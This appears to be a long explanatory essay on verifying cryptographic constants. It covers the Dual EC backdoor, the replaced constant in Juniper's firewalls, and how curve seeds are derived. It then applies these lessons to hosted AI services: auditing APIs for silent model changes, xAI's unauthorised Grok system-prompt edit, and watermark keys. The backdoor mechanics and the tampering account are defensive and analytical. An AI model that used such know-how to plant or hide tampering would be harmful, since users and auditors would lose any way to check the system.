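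The experts who reviewed the affair for NIST heard the same briefings but interpreted them differently. Felten thought an NSA trapdoor highly likely, relying partly on the leaked description of the agency's programme. Lipner wrote on the same day that NIST's history of the algorithm contained "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt by NIST – or NSA" to undermine its security, and that as far as he knew nobody had confirmed the Snowden allegations. The two agreed on the failures of process but disagreed about how much weight to give evidence from outside NIST.

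NIST's own role is also in dispute. Felten believed that its staff had acted in good faith but trusted the wrong partner. Preneel found NIST negligent but declined to judge whether it had been complicit. He had not seen the source documents, and he doubted that they would show any pressure on NIST's staff. The reviewers did not have the NSA's side of the correspondence, which the agency was still vetting for release, and the NSA sent nobody to their main meeting. NIST released a large set of papers on 10 June 2014, four days after the date on Felten's and Lipner's reports.

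No public document records how the NSA made Q, and nobody has produced the secret number. The evidence for intent is circumstantial: a vetoed alternative, a reported payment, and memos that the public knows mainly through a newspaper's summary. It is strong enough that most cryptographers treat the backdoor as real, but it does not show who held the number, whether anyone used it against real traffic, or whether the people who promoted the standard knew of it.

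### What NIST changed

In July 2014 the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST document its work openly, hire more cryptographers and make sure it was able to reject the NSA's advice. It did not recommend that NIST stop consulting the NSA, since federal law requires the consultation and the reviewers recalled that the agency's advice had improved earlier standards. Some of the individual experts asked for more. Ron Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption algorithm, wanted all communication between the two agencies about standards to be in writing and on the public record. Lipner proposed that no NIST standard should contain a secret or undocumented constant "whose origin and effectiveness cannot be explained".

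The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, made a similar request when NIST invited comments on a draft of its new rules. It asked NIST to document every feature of a standard and "the rationale behind choosing particularly critical parameters". It also asked whether NIST trained its staff to recognise attempts at subversion. A documentation rule like this would have forced someone to answer Kelsey's 2004 question about Dual EC in writing or leave a visible gap in the documentation.

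NIST finalised its rules in March 2016 after two rounds of public comment. Their commitment to transparency about provenance and to analysing constants (see the first section) meets much of what the Center had asked for. Kostyuk and Landau single out two other changes. NIST now accepts contributions to its standards only in writing, so that there is a record of who proposed what. When the NSA or another agency helps to design something, NIST names that agency, even where the law forbids it to name the individuals.

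The rule on naming would have mattered in 2006, when the published standard listed two NIST employees as its authors and its title page did not show that the NSA had supplied Dual EC or its constants. It is less clear whether the rule would have deterred the agency, since cryptographers suspected its involvement by 2007 and vendors used the algorithm anyway.

NIST also became less dependent on outside expertise. It had four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC and more than three times as many by 2019, and it now hosts five or six guest researchers a year, some of them paid by foreign governments. For important algorithms it prefers open competitions, in which cryptographers from many countries try to break one another's designs. It had already chosen its main encryption standard this way in 2001. Kostyuk and Landau conclude that the cryptographic community has largely gone back to trusting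 NIST.

NIST (2016) created a web page for the briefings it gave the reviewers and the emails, presentations and meeting notes it released under freedom-of-information law. The page, last updated in August 2025, includes Johnson's reply to Kelsey, which became public only after a leak, a congressional inquiry and several information requests.

In a talk to cryptographers, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) listed NIST's planned improvements: consistent public replies to comments, full lists of co-authors, and an archive of drafts and internal analyses to replace scattered emails. He said these might help prevent another Dual EC, but "mostly they're not enough". He put more hope in independent expertise and a change of culture at NIST. Its staff had long been used to companies pushing their own patents in standards committees, but had much less experience of a participant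 that might want the standard to be weak.

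## The replaced constant in Juniper's firewalls

On 17 December 2015, the network-equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Juniper's chief information officer, Bob Worrall (2015), told customers in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS®* that the code could let a knowledgeable attacker take control of a device and decrypt its VPN connections. These virtual private network connections are encrypted links over the public internet, for example between two company offices. Worrall said he had no reports that anyone had exploited the code, but the company conceded in its technical advisory that there was no way to detect whether anyone had read VPN traffic.

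Juniper did not say what the code did, but outside researchers worked it out. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account. ScreenOS used Dual EC with Juniper's own Q instead of the one in the NIST standard, and in 2012 somebody replaced Juniper's Q with another. Anyone who knew the secret number d behind the new Q could predict the firewall's random numbers, including those that protected VPN traffic.

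The intruder changed only the first coordinate of Q and the stored answer to a self-test that would otherwise have failed. Juniper shipped the altered software from late summer 2012 until the announcement. Somebody also inserted a master password for logging in to the devices, which was unrelated to Dual EC.

### Two safeguards that failed

In October 2013, after NIST advised against using Dual EC, Juniper published a support article saying that ScreenOS used the algorithm safely. According to the article, ScreenOS used "self-generated basis points" instead of NIST's and passed the output of Dual EC through a second, conventional generator called X9.31.

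The second safeguard, X9.31, never ran in the default configuration. It should have been enough on its own, because the holder of d needs to see raw Dual EC output. ScreenOS first filled a 32-byte area of memory with Dual EC output and used those bytes to seed X9.31. A loop was then supposed to overwrite the area with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, counting up from 0 and stopping at 32. But the seeding routine used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop stopped before its first pass and ScreenOS returned the raw Dual EC bytes.

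Each routine looks reasonable when read alone. Checkoway and colleagues say that several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug missed it before one of them, Willem Pinckaers, found it. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS for federal use also missed it and approved the product based on a generator that was never called.

Juniper introduced the mistake in October 2008 with ScreenOS 6.2, the first version with Dual EC. It made several other changes in the same release, some of them involving nonces, the random values that the two ends of a VPN send each other unencrypted while they agree on a key.

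| Feature | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 | Consequence for someone who knows d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | X9.31 | Dual EC, then X9.31 | The secret becomes useful |
| Reseeding of X9.31 | Every 10,000 calls | Every call | All output comes from Dual EC |
| Loop counter | Private to the loop | Shared with the seeding routine | X9.31 never runs |
| Nonce length | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Each nonce reveals a full output block |
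| Nonces prepared in advance | No | Yes | One recorded connection is often enough |

With a 20-byte nonce, an attacker would have had to guess the other 12 bytes of the coordinate, and 2⁹⁶ possibilities are too many to search. The last change matters because someone who knows d can only run the generator forwards. ScreenOS filled its stock of nonces before its stock of private keys, so a connection's nonce was usually generated before the key it helped to expose.

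To test this, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each connection from its own recorded packets. The attack would have failed against some configurations, in particular those that used an older version of the key-exchange protocol with a strong shared password.

As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. The researchers knew of no cryptographic benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes. There may be an innocent reason for preparing nonces in advance, because Dual EC is so slow. In an earlier draft of the study, *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues attributed the whole design to a mixture of deliberate decisions, accidents and oversights.

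Juniper's other safeguard, the self-generated Q, protects users only if nobody knows the corresponding d. The firewalls Juniper was shipping in October 2013 also did not contain the Q the article described, because the intruder had replaced it more than a year earlier.

### The origin of Juniper's first Q

Juniper has never published how it generated its original Q. In Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015), Matthew Green, a co-author of the study, noted that the company could have derived the point safely by hashing an English sentence. There is no sign that it did. If Juniper used a method like this, its old records might still prove it, but no one could prove it from the software alone.

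The repair made this gap more important. In December 2015 Juniper restored its original Q but left the faulty loop in place. This shut out the intruder but would have restored access for anyone who knew the secret behind the original Q. In *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, Worrall (2016) maintained that Dual EC with self-generated points was good enough for the time being, despite "issues" with the second generator. He also promised to replace both generators in the first half of 2016.

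In a June 2020 letter, reprinted in cyberwar.nl's *U.S. Senators and Members of Congress probe Juniper Networks* (2020), sixteen members of Congress asked Juniper why it had used a different Q, who had generated the value, and how. They also asked why the company's 2009 application for federal certification had left out Dual EC. One possible reason is that certified products had to use the listed points, which ScreenOS did not.

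Juniper Networks (2020) answered none of these questions in its reply. The company said that it relied heavily on NIST standards, did not deploy backdoors, and was withholding details that might compromise proprietary information. *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from the Office of Representative Stephen F. Lynch, reports that Juniper did confirm that it had added Dual EC "at the request of a customer" but refused to name the customer.

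Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reported that the customer was the US Department of Defense, which had made some future contracts conditional on Juniper using the algorithm. Bloomberg's sources were a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees, all unnamed, and the department declined to discuss the matter. The report does not explain why Juniper's Q differed from the NSA's. If the department wanted the NSA's backdoor, it would presumably have wanted the NSA's Q, unless someone also held a secret for Juniper's.

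Bloomberg also attributed the 2012 intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Juniper has publicly blamed only a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. Nobody has published d, the secret value for the intruders' Q, either, so the claim that they could read traffic rests on the assumption that they were unlikely to replace Q without knowing d.

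Juniper told Congress that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That may be true of how the hackers got into its network. Once inside, though, they could set up the firewalls for eavesdropping by changing one constant and the expected answer in its test, because the firewalls already contained the rest of the code they needed.

### How outsiders found the change

The researchers had no access to Juniper's source code, but they could compare releases of its firmware, the finished software that customers download and install. Juniper made this easier by issuing, along with its new releases, copies of older ones with the unauthorised code removed. Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) noted that these were the best material for comparison because they differed so little from the originals.

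ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a blog post written two days after the announcement, describes the search. People compared the readable text extracted from an affected release and its repaired version, and found that one long number had changed. The five numbers just before it were standard parameters of the curve P-256, so the changed one probably had a cryptographic purpose too. Ralf-Philipp Weinmann read the machine code and found that the program treated the number as the first coordinate of a point. He then found an error message containing "EC PRNG", which pointed to an elliptic-curve random-number generator. Juniper's 2013 support article confirmed that these products used Dual EC with non-standard points.

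The later study, by Checkoway and colleagues, took much longer. They analyzed dozens of ScreenOS releases going back almost a decade, converting the machine code into a readable form and naming its functions themselves. This let them trace the problem to 2008, four years before the intrusion that Juniper had announced.

No outsider is known to have noticed the new Q during the three years when anyone with the firmware could have found it. Juniper's announcement prompted outsiders to look. Because they had access to the software, they could check the company's account, and they found that its 2013 assurances were wrong and that its fix depended on another unexplained number.

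An outside observer without the secret could not have detected the swap, because the firewalls' output looked the same with either Q. Because of a programming error, the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce were never zero. In properly random nonces, a run of 600 without a zero in either position would occur less than 1% of the time. An observer who knew about the error could have recognised raw Dual EC output, and so discovered that X9.31 was not working as intended. But the error was the same in both versions, so it could not show that anyone had replaced Q.

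### Standards, shipped products and hosted services

A published standard is the easiest of these to inspect. The Dual_EC_DRBG standard listed P and Q, and Shumow and Ferguson needed nothing else to show that a backdoor was possible. Old editions also remain available, so cryptographers could examine the step NIST added in 2007.

Examining a constant in shipped software takes more skill, because somebody has to extract it and work out what it does. Customers and archives keep copies of old versions, so the manufacturer cannot recall them all, even if it issues an update.

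A hosted AI service runs on the operator's computers, so customers see its answers but not its watermark key or filter threshold. Shumow and Ferguson could not have started their work on such a service, because they could not have read the constants. The Juniper researchers would have had no releases to compare, and an operator that overwrites a setting may leave no copy of the old value. An operator could still find and announce an unauthorised change, as Juniper did, but outsiders could not check what it had put back unless it gave them access.

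They can still test the answers. Some services return log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each word or word fragment. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes how to use them to detect changes as small as a single step of further training. Only 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities on request, and the study found that third parties hardly monitored such services for changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another method for models whose weights are public, where an auditor can compare the service with a known original.

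Legitimate adjustments complicate these tests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for catching providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model, has to allow for honest providers that alter their output through undocumented settings and default instructions. All three methods test for changes in the model. Moving a threshold could affect which requests a service refuses without changing the model, and a tester who noticed more refusals would still not know whether someone had moved the threshold, retrained the filter or rewritten the model's instructions. A new watermark key could be even harder to notice if only someone who holds the key can see the pattern.

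An incident at Elon Musk's company xAI in May 2025 is a close parallel in a hosted service, although it involved text instead of a number. The company's chatbot, Grok, follows standing instructions from its operator, called a system prompt. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May. Users noticed because Grok began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A subtler change would have been much harder for them to notice. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had got access to the prompt or why the company had initially missed the change.

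### Why a record needs a log of changes

If Juniper had generated its first Q in 2008 by hashing a sentence in front of witnesses and had published every detail, the record would have settled any question about the original value. The record would still have been accurate after 2012, when customers were running a different Q, but it would not have revealed the change. Someone would still have had to check whether the Q in use matched the published one.

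A log of changes addresses this. Each entry would give the date, the software version, who approved the change and why, and the new value or, if the value is private, a commitment to it. Somebody must then compare the log with the system in service. For a product like ScreenOS, customers could do this by extracting Q from each release. For a hosted service, the comparison needs an auditor with access to the servers or some technical proof of what is running there. None of the work on Juniper proposes such logs for AI settings, so this is an inference from the case. The need seems greater for AI because a company may have good reason to adjust a threshold every time it retrains a filter, whereas NIST left P and Q unchanged for eight years.

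Where the log is kept matters as much as what is in it. The intruder at Juniper changed the self-test's expected answer along with the constant, so the test still passed. Juniper told Congress in a letter that the attacker also got past its source code integrity protections. If Bloomberg's account is right, the hackers made the change on a server where Juniper prepared new releases, and a log covering only the engineers' copy of the code might have missed it. The comparison has to use the finished release or the running system, and the reference copy has to be kept where no one who can change the setting can edit it.

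One way to protect the log itself is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one and publish the latest hash. Rewriting an old entry changes every hash after it, so outsiders who saved one of those hashes before the change can see the mismatch without learning any of the private values.

An operator or intruder can still change the running value without logging the change. xAI's response to the Grok incident has this weakness. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI would publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. Readers can follow changes to the published text, but they cannot confirm from it that Grok is using that text. xAI also promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, because whoever made the May edit had bypassed the existing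 process.

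## What a published derivation proves about a constant

A log of changes can show that the constant in a product is still the one its maker published, but it can't show that the maker chose it honestly. Cryptographers have argued since the late 1990s about what would. Most of the argument concerns the constants in the equations of elliptic curves. For example, P-256, one of the Dual EC curves, has the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a prime, where b is a constant that somebody had to choose.

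Some values of b give curves that are easy to break. Anyone can test for the publicly known weaknesses, but whoever chooses b might know of another. If the chooser publishes b with no explanation, as the French information-security agency ANSSI did for a curve in 2011, the public tests are the user's only protection. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) showed how weak that protection is in *How to manipulate curve standards*, a satire written as advice to a saboteur. In 78 minutes on one processor core, they found a curve that passes the public tests although its b consists almost entirely of a repeated joke in hexadecimal digits, which is a harmless stand-in for a secret weakness.

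### Hashing a published seed

The 1999 American banking standard X9.62 included a stricter method. Whoever chooses the curve picks a number called a seed, hashes it, computes the curve's coefficient b from the result, and publishes the seed with the curve.

For P-256, the seed has 160 bits. A checker hashes it with SHA-1, an older hash function, then adds one to the seed and hashes the result. The checker joins the two hashes and keeps the last 255 bits as a number c. The check succeeds if b²c and −27 leave the same remainder when divided by the curve's prime. Nobody can feasibly run SHA-1 backwards, so someone who wants a particular b cannot work out a seed that produces it.

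The chooser can still try many seeds and keep the one that gives the best result. Even an honest search discards hundreds of seeds, because all the NIST curves of this type have a prime number of points, and few candidates do. In a test of a million curves slightly smaller than P-256, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues found that only about one in 270 had this property. A dishonest chooser might discard billions of seeds, and the published seed would look the same as one from an honest search.

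Soon after NIST announced its curves in 1999, the cryptographer Michael Scott objected that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could generate a million seeds to find one that gave such a curve. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* (Bernstein and Lange, 2024) reprints his message.

Fifteen years later, the BADA55 Research Team (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues) ran a search of this kind with a harmless target. They generated about 250 "verifiably hashed" curves in about two days on a cluster of 41 graphics processors, and presented three. All three pass the standard security tests, and in each one b is the hash of a published seed. Each b also begins with the hexadecimal digits BADA55EC, which happens by chance once in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) tries.

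The search needed no special equipment. Each processor computed 170 million hashes a second, so the cluster found the pattern more than once a second. The team had made its security tests strict enough that only about one in 2¹⁵ of the resulting curves passes. At that rate a search should take about six hours, and the team reports finding the 256-bit curve within seven. They used a newer hash function than NIST's and a simpler formula for b. Both choices sped up the search and would have been easy to defend as improvements.

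The check in X9.62 confirms only that somebody computed a hash correctly, and it would succeed even if the seed were a telephone number. It therefore does not prove that the parameters were random, although X9.62 had claimed that it "serves as proof" of this.

### Counting the chooser's tries

Suppose a fraction e of all candidates has a hidden weakness, and the chooser can test N of them. If the candidates are independent, the chance that none of them is weak is (1 − e)ᴺ, so the chance of finding at least one is

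1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

Bernstein and Lange give this formula for curves in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016). If e is one in a million, an honest chooser who takes the first acceptable candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of picking a weak one. A dishonest chooser has a 9.5% chance of finding one in 100,000 tries, about 63% in a million, and 95% in three million.

Outsiders don't know e, which may well be zero. A derivation record can at most limit N. How much that matters depends on the kind of constant. For Dual EC's Q, even a hashed seed would have been excellent evidence.

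A dishonest chooser of Q needs to know the secret multiplier that links Q to P. Suppose the chooser had prepared a list of 2⁸⁰ points with known multipliers, far more than any computer could store. The curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points, so a point derived from a hash would be on the list with probability 2⁻¹⁷⁶. Even after trying 2⁸⁰ seeds, the chooser would have less than one chance in 10²⁸ of a match. This protection requires the hash to supply Q's coordinate directly. If the procedure instead used the hash as a multiplier and set Q to that multiple of P, the multiplier would be public.

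According to Project Bullrun, an appendix to the Dual EC standard explained how to choose alternative points P and Q "verifiably at random", the phrase that standards of the period used for hashing a published seed. The standard discouraged this, but a user who followed such a procedure and published the seed would have had good evidence that nobody knew d.

Certicom, which tried to patent Dual EC's backdoor as an escrow key, had earlier published challenges in which contestants had to find the multiplier linking two points. According to *Rigidity*, a page on Bernstein and Lange's SafeCurves website, Certicom derived both points by a fixed procedure so that it could not have chosen the multiplier in advance.

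### Digits of well-known numbers

For curves, Scott proposed replacing the seed with the digits of π. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues quote his method, which sets b to as many digits as fit, then increases b by one at a time until the curve has a prime number of points. A checker needs only the digits of π and a program that counts points. Cryptographers call numbers from such simple public sources nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, after the magician who shows an empty sleeve before a trick. Hash functions often use them. For example, MD5 uses sines of whole numbers, and SHA-1 uses square roots.

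Brainpool, a German consortium, adopted a version of this idea in 2005. It took its seeds from the digits of Euler's number (2.718...) and hashed them to get the curve's coefficients, moving to the next seed whenever a curve failed the tests. It used digits of π for the primes. The checker recomputes the whole sequence, including the failures, so the chooser cannot secretly skip a candidate.

Whoever chooses a constant still designs the procedure that derives it. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues listed the choices they thought the public would accept for a similar 224-bit curve, and counted the options they had implemented for each.

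| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Starting number, such as π, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | almost 34 |
| Where to begin reading its digits, and whether to round | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
| Length of the hash input | 6 |
| Byte order | 2 |
| How to get one coefficient's seed from the other's | 8 |

None of these choices looks important, but together they allow nearly a million procedures. The researchers tried about that many, looking for one whose first acceptable curve had the digits BADA55 somewhere in its first coefficient. That should happen by chance about once in 136,000 tries, so they could expect seven or eight successes.

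One successful procedure starts from cos(1). The researchers presented it as a tidier version of Brainpool's and gave a plausible reason for every step. They also published a second procedure, which starts from e. If they had published only one, a reader could have suspected them of generating a few curves, noticing an amusing string, and then claiming to have been looking for it. That is much less likely when two curves contain the same string.

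The researchers estimate that someone choosing a curve could have more than a billion procedures to pick from by also varying the prime and the shape of the curve. Jean-Philippe Aumasson, another cryptographer, later posted a program that generates close to two million nothing-up-my-sleeve constants. In the researchers' experience, people who see only one finished procedure notice a few ways it could have been different and find it inconceivable that there could be a million.

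This doesn't mean that anyone at Brainpool searched. Even a billion procedures are far fewer than the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds for a NIST curve, so Brainpool's method does reduce the chooser's freedom, but by less than it appears to.

### Smallest values and public draws

Instead of deriving a constant from a hash or a famous number, a designer can state the requirements it must meet and take the smallest value that meets them. Curve25519, which Bernstein introduced in 2006, is the best-known example. Its prime is 2²⁵⁵ − 19 and its equation is y² = x³ + Ax² + x, where A is 486,662. To check that A is the smallest acceptable value, someone has to test about 120,000 smaller candidates and confirm that each fails at least one of the stated requirements.

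SafeCurves rates the curve "fully rigid", its highest grade, which means the designer has explained the whole process and was free to choose only the criteria. Bernstein had an interest in that rating, but the reasons are public and readers can judge them. One rule excludes 358,990 and 464,586 as values of A because of what the designer calls a "theoretical possibility" that a user's secret key could match a certain prime. Without that rule, A would have been 358,990.

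The criteria therefore leave the chooser some freedom. Microsoft researchers proposed a set of curves in 2014 by a similar method, which the curves' supporters said offered no opportunities for manipulation. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues found that plausible variations on the method could produce hundreds of thousands of curves. They also found that varying the criteria for Bernstein's own design could produce hundreds of curves, each the fastest to meet some reasonable set of requirements.

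SafeCurves expects public research to produce agreement on the right criteria. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, is less hopeful. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he calls rigidity overrated because reasonable people disagree about the best design and can find rational arguments for many choices. His objection and the BADA55 results both support the conclusion that a persuasive reason for every choice is weak evidence if the chooser wrote the reasons after seeing the result.

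The chooser can avoid this difficulty with public randomness by publishing the complete procedure before the seed exists. The procedure takes its seed from a named future event that nobody can predict or control, such as a particular lottery draw. A checker confirms that the announcement came before the draw, looks up the winning numbers, and recomputes the constant. The public ceremony that Felten wanted for P and Q could have worked this way. The chooser may still have many procedures to pick from, but can't find out before the draw which constant each would produce.

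Whoever runs the draw could still abandon it after seeing the outcome, perhaps by blaming a technical fault, and hold another. Each abandoned draw adds one to N. Ten restarts would be hard to hide and would still give only about one chance in 100,000 of finding a weakness that affects one in a million constants.

Some cryptographers think the draw is unnecessary. A participant in a mailing-list discussion titled *Million Dollar Curve* argued that designers need primes of a special form for speed, so they cannot pick them at random, and that minimising the remaining constant works as well as randomising it. Minimising does work as well if everyone already agrees on the criteria, but if the chooser also sets the criteria, a later draw gives protection that minimising doesn't.

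A public constant, such as a curve, can also be entirely predictable and still secure. SafeCurves attributes the belief that it must be random to a confusion with secret keys, which lose security if they are not random enough. Choosing a constant at random is useful because it takes the decision away from the chooser, but it leaves the same chance e of an accidental weakness as any other honest method.

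### The Brainpool curves that did not match

All of these methods depend on somebody checking. While preparing their satire, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues wrote a program that followed Brainpool's 2005 procedure, and the 224-bit curve it generated did not match the one in Brainpool's standard. Brainpool had published curves in seven sizes, from 160 to 512 bits, and only the 512-bit curve came from the stated procedure.

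The cause was a small difference in how the program moved from one seed to the next. According to the standard, once the procedure finds a suitable first coefficient, it uses the next seed for the second coefficient and starts over if the curve fails. The procedure that actually produces the curves keeps trying seeds for the second coefficient until that coefficient meets one particular condition, and only then tests the curve.

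Readers of the standard could have spotted the problem in four of the curve sizes without running any code. The standard lists the seeds for both coefficients, which should differ by exactly one under the stated procedure but differ by more at these four sizes.

An internet standards document about the curves gave a correct procedure a few years later. The researchers found no correction to the original and no mention of the mismatch in Brainpool's documents or on its website. They suggest that the public may never have tried to verify the curves. This is an inference, since someone could have noticed the mismatch and kept quiet, and whoever wrote the later document had at least obtained a working procedure. But the mismatch went without public comment for about nine years, even though the curves were promoted mainly as ones anyone could verify.

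Nothing suggests that the error was sabotage. It probably gave nobody an advantage, and the corrected procedure is about as constrained as the original. The error shows that a published derivation can be wrong without anyone acting in bad faith, and that people being able to check a derivation is little reassurance that it is correct.

### The lost seeds of the NIST curves

The NIST curves pass their hash checks, but nobody can explain the seeds. Jerry Solinas of the NSA supplied them in the late 1990s, and NIST published the curves in a federal standard in 2000. SEC 2, an industry standard from the same year, says the curves came from "repeatedly selecting a random seed" until one gave suitable parameters.

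Solinas remembered it differently. He wrote to Bernstein in July 2014, amused to be the villain of the satire, and Bernstein asked him where the seeds had come from. Solinas replied that his team had made them by hashing "a humorous message", probably with SHA-1, but he couldn't remember the exact words or the details of the hashing. The following year he added that the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", probably with a counter. Bob Reiter, who had written the code, didn't remember either, and they could find no archives; Solinas wrote that they "really didn't think it would ever matter".

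If he was right, SEC 2's description is wrong, since a joke with a counter is not a random seed. Bernstein and Lange tried many variations of the phrase by computer before giving up. Steve Weis, who has published research on the seeds, filed a freedom-of-information request, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* (2019), asking NIST for any documents about how the curves were chosen.

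After Solinas died in early 2023, Valsorda and a group of donors offered $12,288 for the original phrases behind five of the seeds. They would pay half for the first phrase and half for the complete set, and triple the sum if the winner gave it to charity. In July 2026, Valsorda's page still listed the offer, with no winner or cancellation announced.

Solinas thought the details would "prove our innocence". Bernstein and Lange disagree, because they count well over a billion plausible ways to write such a request by changing the names, the punctuation, the size of the raise or the format of the counter. Someone looking for a one-in-a-billion weakness could have searched through such phrases as easily as through random numbers. Finding the phrase would support Solinas's account of what his team did, but it couldn't show how many other phrases they had tried.

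Valsorda accepts that the phrase would not be a complete guarantee, but he doesn't think the curves are weak, partly because of an argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes. They say a search through seeds could have succeeded with 1997 computers only if weak curves were so common that other researchers would surely have found the weakness since. Bernstein and Lange reply that people find weaknesses by studying possible attacks, however many curves are affected, and that most of the relevant experts now work on other things. They also describe an indirect search that could have found a curve with a much rarer weakness. Koblitz and Menezes think this search was almost certainly beyond the NSA's means in 1997, while Bernstein and Lange put its cost at about a tenth of the agency's budget.

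Valsorda also finds the comparison with Dual EC reassuring. The holder of d has a secret that nobody else can feasibly work out, whereas anyone who discovers a curve's weakness can exploit it, including foreign agencies. An agency that also has to protect its own country's communications would take a large risk by recommending a weak curve. This is a good reason to doubt that the NSA planted a weakness, and nobody has published one in more than twenty-five years. But because a few lines of code and a sentence are missing from the files, users have to rely on such arguments about motive and plausibility.

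### Requirements for a good record

The chooser has to fix the criteria and the procedure before seeing any results, and be able to prove it. A publication date is enough proof if the procedure can be public, and a dated commitment is enough if it can't. Without such proof, a reader has to assume that the chooser tried every alternative they could have defended, and the BADA55 work suggests that readers will greatly underestimate how many such alternatives there were.

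The derivation should also involve few free choices. Reusing an existing standard's hash function, digit order and seed length is better than improving on them, even when the improvements are real, because each new decision multiplies N. Where some freedom is unavoidable, it becomes far less useful to the chooser if the procedure includes an input that the chooser can't control and that becomes known only after the procedure is fixed. The digits of π don't meet the second condition, because a chooser can look them up first and then design a procedure around them.

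Someone other than whoever chose the constant has to repeat the computation from the written description. Rerunning the original program would not have exposed Brainpool's error, because that program presumably produced the published curves every time. Outsiders found the mismatch when they wrote a new program from the text. A record should therefore name who repeated the derivation, when, and from which document.

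These requirements would have been easy to meet for Q. A computer can hash a seed to a point in a fraction of a second, and any cryptographer on the drafting committee could have repeated the calculation.

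## Watermark keys and how their use can be checked

A published seed would have cleared Q of suspicion, but a company cannot publish the seed of a secret watermark key. It has to offer other evidence, and the evidence worth requesting depends on how the key works.

### How a keyed text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws one at random. Often several tokens would do equally well. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "grey" or "overcast". A text watermark is a pattern across many such choices.

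Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the method on which much later work builds. With a secret key, it works as follows:

1. Before the model picks a token, the software hashes the key together with the token or tokens just before it.
2. The result seeds a pseudorandom generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
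3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the model's scores for green tokens, so the model picks them more often.
4. The chosen token then helps to determine the division at the next position.

The bonus affects the output only where more than one token is plausible. After "Barack", "Obama" is so likely that it is usually selected even when it is red.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recomputes the division at each position and counts the green tokens. The lists change at each position and look random without the key, so a writer who doesn't know it will pick green tokens only as often as chance predicts.

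Take a text of 200 words, count each word as one token, and suppose that half the vocabulary is green at every position. An unmarked text should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.07. If the detector finds 140, the surplus measured in standard deviations is

z = (140 − 100) / √50 = 5.66.

An unmarked text would score that high about one time in 130 million. For other text lengths and list sizes, the formula is z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)), where T is the number of tokens, γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary, and G is the number of green tokens found.

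The score needed to count as a detection is a policy choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use 4 as their example. In a 200-token text, a score above 4 requires at least 129 green tokens, and the false-positive rate is about 3 in 100,000. A service that checked a million unmarked texts would wrongly flag about 30. In a test on about 500 marked texts of 200 tokens each, the average text had 159.5 green tokens and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of the texts. It mostly missed predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised.

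These false-positive rates come from a formula that treats every token as an independent coin toss, but real text repeats itself. If a phrase is green, every repetition adds to the score, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting it only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that the z-score test produces more false alarms than the formula predicts. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a million unmarked texts, set so that they should raise ten false alarms. One version of the green-list method raised ten, and another raised 136. A company that quotes a false-positive rate should therefore be able to show that it measured the rate on real text.

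### SynthID in late 2026

SynthID is a family of Google DeepMind watermarks that work differently in each medium. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes the text version as a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. Several pseudorandom functions score the tokens, and the software outputs the winner. The detector looks for the statistical trace of these tournaments, much as a green-list detector looks for surplus green tokens.

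For images, a trained neural network called the encoder makes tiny changes to the finished picture, and a matching network, the decoder, reads them. The two networks together serve roughly as the key. Google can keep improving the decoder but cannot freely change the encoder, because the decoder still has to recognise pictures already in circulation.

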